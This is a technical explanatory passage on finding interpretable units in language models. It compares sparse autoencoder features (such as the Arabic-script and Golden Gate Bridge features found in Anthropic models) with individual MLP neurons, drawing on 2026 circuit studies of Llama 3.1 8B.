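The theory of superposition favours the last explanation, that language models have to represent more concepts. Researchers have tested the theory directly only in toy networks. For full-sized language models, the best evidence is that performance fell when SoLU suppressed shared features and recovered when normalisation restored them. This suggests that language models benefit from sharing neurons, but showing that they benefit more than vision networks do would require the same experiment in a vision network.

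## Are there better units than neurons for finding concepts in language models?

There are probably better units than neurons if the aim is to find ones that people can describe. Researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find directions in a model's activations, and people find these directions much easier to describe than neurons. Some respond to a single landmark or person in several languages. But the autoencoder never accounts for all of the model's activity, and the directions it finds depend on its size. Neurons have recently worked about as well for tracing how a model does a particular task.

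### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a large amount of text through a language model, record one layer's activations at each token, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. The model itself doesn't change. If x is the list of activations at one token, the first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ a constant. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off or on with some strength. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ and adds up the directions of the active features:

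x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where b is another list of constants. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ, as in the autoencoder that produced the face neuron. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

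The autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, so it could represent the same activations in many ways, and the penalty determines which one it learns. For example, in the pentagon of five features on two neurons, feature B at strength 1 produces activations of 0.309 and 0.951, and so do A and C together, each at strength 1.618. The penalty is λ for the first solution and 3.24λ for the second, so training leads to the first, which is correct if only B was present.

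The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate the strength of features. If a feature has a true strength of 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder assigns it a strength of 1 − λ/2.

A learned feature is therefore a neuron in the autoencoder and a direction in the language model. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. People or language models name the features afterwards from the text that activates them, so the mistakes researchers made in naming neurons can happen again.

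The idea of looking for better units predates current language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues turned lists of numbers representing words into sparse codes. People's success rate on a test of how well they could make sense of individual dimensions rose from 46% to 92%.

### Features and neurons in a one-layer model

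In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Researchers had first tried to train models without polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different things, but gave up. Even when they let only one neuron be active at a time, which rules out superposition, neurons still responded to several things. They explain this with a made-up example. Suppose every text contains one of four equally likely features, each of which determines the next token, and the model has a single on-or-off neuron. If the neuron is active only for the first feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is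 active for the first two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

They therefore left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations. They mostly analyzed the one with 4,096 features.

One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens that activate it strongly and 25% of those that barely activate it. Setting the feature to zero made Arabic text harder for the model to predict. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons have a weight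 of at least 0.1 in the feature's direction.

The researchers chose Arabic script, which is an easy case, so they also compared typical features with typical neurons. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from 11 evenly spaced bands between zero and the highest activation, so a feature could not score well on its top examples alone. The table shows this test and two others.

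| Test | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median blind rating (above 8 means "quite interpretable") | 12 | 0 |
| How often Claude, given a description, could tell which tokens the unit makes more likely (guessing scores 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second model trained from a different random start | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A rating of 0 means that Jermyn could not guess what the neuron might represent. The blind rating is the best evidence in this section that learned features are easier to understand than neurons, though only one person, who was on the team, did the rating, and the model was tiny.

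An autoencoder might also find patterns that come from the text rather than the model. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the model's weights and training another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new autoencoder's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model. These activations came from the residual stream, the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, and not from MLP neurons. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

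One feature in the largest autoencoder responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. The autoencoder was trained only on text, but the feature is also active for pictures of the bridge. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Greek and Russian. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

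They then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation while the model answered questions, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, but the feature never reaches such a value without intervention.

A feature for mistakes in computer code gave better causal evidence because the researchers both raised and lowered its activation. When they raised it, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they made it strongly negative, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug.

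To check whether the autoencoder's features just duplicated neurons, Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of features with every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that 0.3 is very high, because correlations in a simulation with random numbers never reached 0.02. Random numbers are a weak comparison, since any two units that respond to the same broad topic will correlate. A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature, so the two are related but far from identical.

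### Are these features grandmother cells?

The bridge feature meets the "however presented" part of the definition better than any neuron found in a language model, since it responds to the bridge in different languages and in pictures. But the Wikipedia sentences are a small test of recall, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring recall rigorously. The forum post suggests searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and checking how often the feature is inactive.

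The feature does worse at responding only to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 of the texts that activated the feature fitted its description. Reading the resulting graph by eye, the post's author estimated that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and that the typical text that activates it is unrelated to the bridge.

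A commenter who had worked with the author replied that strong activations affect the model's predictions more, so they should count for more. Templeton and colleagues make the same point. This is a good reason to name the feature after its strongest activations, but it doesn't show that the feature responds to nothing else. The feature is much like CLIP's Donald Trump neuron, which was precise at high activations and responded more weakly to his associates.

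The main difference between the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a grandmother cell is that Claude represents the bridge as a direction, a pattern across many activations, and only the autoencoder has a single unit for it. Defenders of distributed codes would expect this. Later layers can arguably read a direction about as easily as a dedicated neuron, so the difference may hardly affect the model's computation. But defending the grandmother-cell hypothesis on those grounds changes it from a claim about single cells to a claim about what a network can read out.

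The autoencoders also found features for Margaret Thatcher, Albert Einstein, Rosalind Franklin and other famous people. Less famous things often had none. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appears in text. The researchers estimate that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion working features. The model can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

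### One feature or eleven?

The number of features for a concept depends on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest of the three autoencoders had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Some splits reflect real distinctions. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, while their autoencoder with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token because its tokeniser merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit on its own can't precede another digit. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected the model to make.

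Bricken and colleagues suspect that there is an ideal list of features, and that a small autoencoder summarizes it. If so, splitting features does little harm, since a researcher can choose the level of detail. But no one has such a list to compare the results with. Choosing an autoencoder's size also raises the earlier problem of what counts as one thing, a slice of toast or toast in general.

A related fault, absorption, is harder to excuse because it leaves a feature with gaps that its name doesn't predict. The sparsity penalty can cause it. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for cities in Texas and another for Dallas, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Both should be active on the word "Dallas", for a total penalty of 2λ. If the Dallas feature's direction becomes the sum of the two, it has length √2, and that feature can represent both alone with a penalty of 1.41λ. The "cities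 in Texas" feature is then inactive on Dallas but still active on Houston. The Arabic feature has similar-looking gaps. It is inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where a different Arabic feature is active.

### What the features leave out

Autoencoders never reconstruct a model's activations exactly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. To measure how this error affects predictions, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations of an MLP layer with the reconstruction and kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. With 131,072 features, 256 for every neuron, they kept 94.5%.

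Training larger autoencoders takes a lot of computing power. Templeton and colleagues think they may have found only a small fraction of the features in the one place they examined, and that finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model did. About 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so much of the added capacity was unused.

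Different autoencoders may also find different features. The forum post compared 22 safety-related features from the smallest autoencoder with the published list for the largest and found matches for only seven. Another user replied that the lists were probably incomplete, which makes the count weak evidence. Later work raises the same concern. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", and it cites a paper called "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". The correlation of 0.72 between features from two models suggests that many features recur, and more reliably than neurons, but it falls well short of showing that there is a fixed list of features.

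Sparse autoencoders also compete with simpler methods that use labelled examples. For instance, a researcher can subtract a model's average activations on texts without a concept from its average activations on texts with it, and use the difference as a direction for that concept. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such supervised methods often do better than autoencoders, citing two papers from 2025. One of these, on steering what models write, has the phrase "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" in its title. Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, who led the 2026 paper, also co-wrote this one, so the two are not independent judgements.

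Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in a few cases. They built directions by subtraction, could not interpret any of them, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model as expected. But they used only the handful of examples they had used to find each feature, and they warned that the result might not hold with more. Supervised methods also find only the concepts that someone thought to label, while an autoencoder can find concepts nobody was looking for, such as the feature for base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

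Some concepts may not correspond to a small set of features. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for features that represent relations between words, such as the relation of "dog" to the more specific "beagle" or to the more general "animal". They trained a probe to recognise these relations, then switched off the features it relied on most, up to 1% of the 32,768 available. In Llama 3.1 8B, this easily removed the signal for the relation to a more specific word. The signal for the relation to a more general word mostly survived, which suggests that the model stores it redundantly. They measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's output, and the effects in two smaller models were weak or unstable.

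### The case for going back to neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because they had measured the wrong activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer computes 14,336 activations, one per neuron, and then multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, that mixes them into a shorter list. Earlier studies of how models do particular tasks had treated the entries in this shorter list as neurons. Only the activations before the projection have a privileged basis, in which single neurons are special.

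To compare the two, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject. A typical pair of inputs is "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". They measured the model's preference m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They then fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activation and calculated

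faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the whole model − m with no units),

where "no units" means that all of them are at their averages. If the whole model's preference is 6, the preference with no units is 1 and the circuit's is 5.5, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else alone. This "completeness" score should be close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

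Units were ranked on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and the circuits were tested on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of neurons before the projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the mixed values after it.

They were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The remaining gap came from the way the researchers ranked the units. The usual ranking averages the effect of many small changes in a unit's activation, which is slow and noisy in a deep model. A newer method, RelP, instead holds the nonlinear steps at the values they have for the sentence in question, which makes the calculation much simpler. It then scores each unit as

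score = (activation for this sentence − activation for the paired sentence) × (effect on m of a small change in the unit).

With this ranking, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, reproduced its preference almost perfectly, about as well as autoencoder features did. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models. Unlike autoencoder features, neurons require no second network and leave no reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues had obtained small circuits by training models with very few connections, whereas this circuit comes from an ordinary model.

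The 200 neurons were enough to choose between a verb's two forms, which is a narrower task than handling grammar. The researchers fixed only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working. The averages also came from sentences of the same kind, so they preserved what those sentences share, such as being in English and about to reach a verb.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An earlier study of a Claude model had found features for these steps using transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but learn to imitate a model's MLP layers.

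The automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers read the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated for them, picked 23 neurons that seemed meaningful and sorted them into six clusters, which matched those in the Claude study. They then multiplied the activations of each cluster by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer.

| Cluster | Neurons | Some of what they respond to | Did changing it alter the top answer? |
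|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word in English; the word in several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | The word in English; the word in several languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Not specified | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases that involve capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | One responds to words ending in "un" | Yes |

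The changes in the model's output matched the clusters' labels. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas cluster, the model still named a state capital, but of another state.

Arora and colleagues also tested the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" cluster, which was automatically described as responding to the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. In most of 50 questions of this type, changing this one neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where changing one neuron altered the answer as predicted. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also chose neurons differently. Huang and colleagues chose them by their descriptions or their correlations with words, while Arora and colleagues chose them by their effect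 on the answer.

### Few neurons can still be polysemantic neurons

A small circuit shows that a task depends on few neurons, but those neurons may also do other things. If Llama 3.1 8B used a different circuit of 200 neurons for each of 10,000 tasks, its average neuron would belong to about four circuits.

The neurons in the circuits often don't correspond neatly to single concepts. The only two neurons in the Dallas cluster respond mainly to Houston and to various places in Texas, so neither is a Dallas neuron. The "un" neuron presumably helps because "Austin" ends in a similar sound or spelling, and it would be just as useful for many other words. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", one important neuron activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another activates positively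 on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

This also explains why the results of Arora and colleagues (2026) don't contradict the blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues (2023). Arora and colleagues counted how many units a task needs, and neurons did as well as features. Bricken and colleagues tested whether a person could say what a unit responds to, and features did much better than neurons. Their neurons were the activations before the output projection, so the objection to earlier comparisons doesn't apply.

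Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They made the Dallas example readable by choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, but the other 234 also had high scores. They had also left out 12 neurons that are active whatever the question. They call for better automatic descriptions and a principled way to group neurons, and say that their later system largely provides this.

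Other researchers are trying to split neurons into simpler parts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) breaks a neuron's weights into finer "channels", extracted one at a time. *DUNE* (2026) splits polysemantic units in vision models and in two small language models, and compares the results with autoencoders of similar size. But in the language models it starts from the mixed values after the output projection, so the comparison can't show how much splitting would improve on the neurons themselves.
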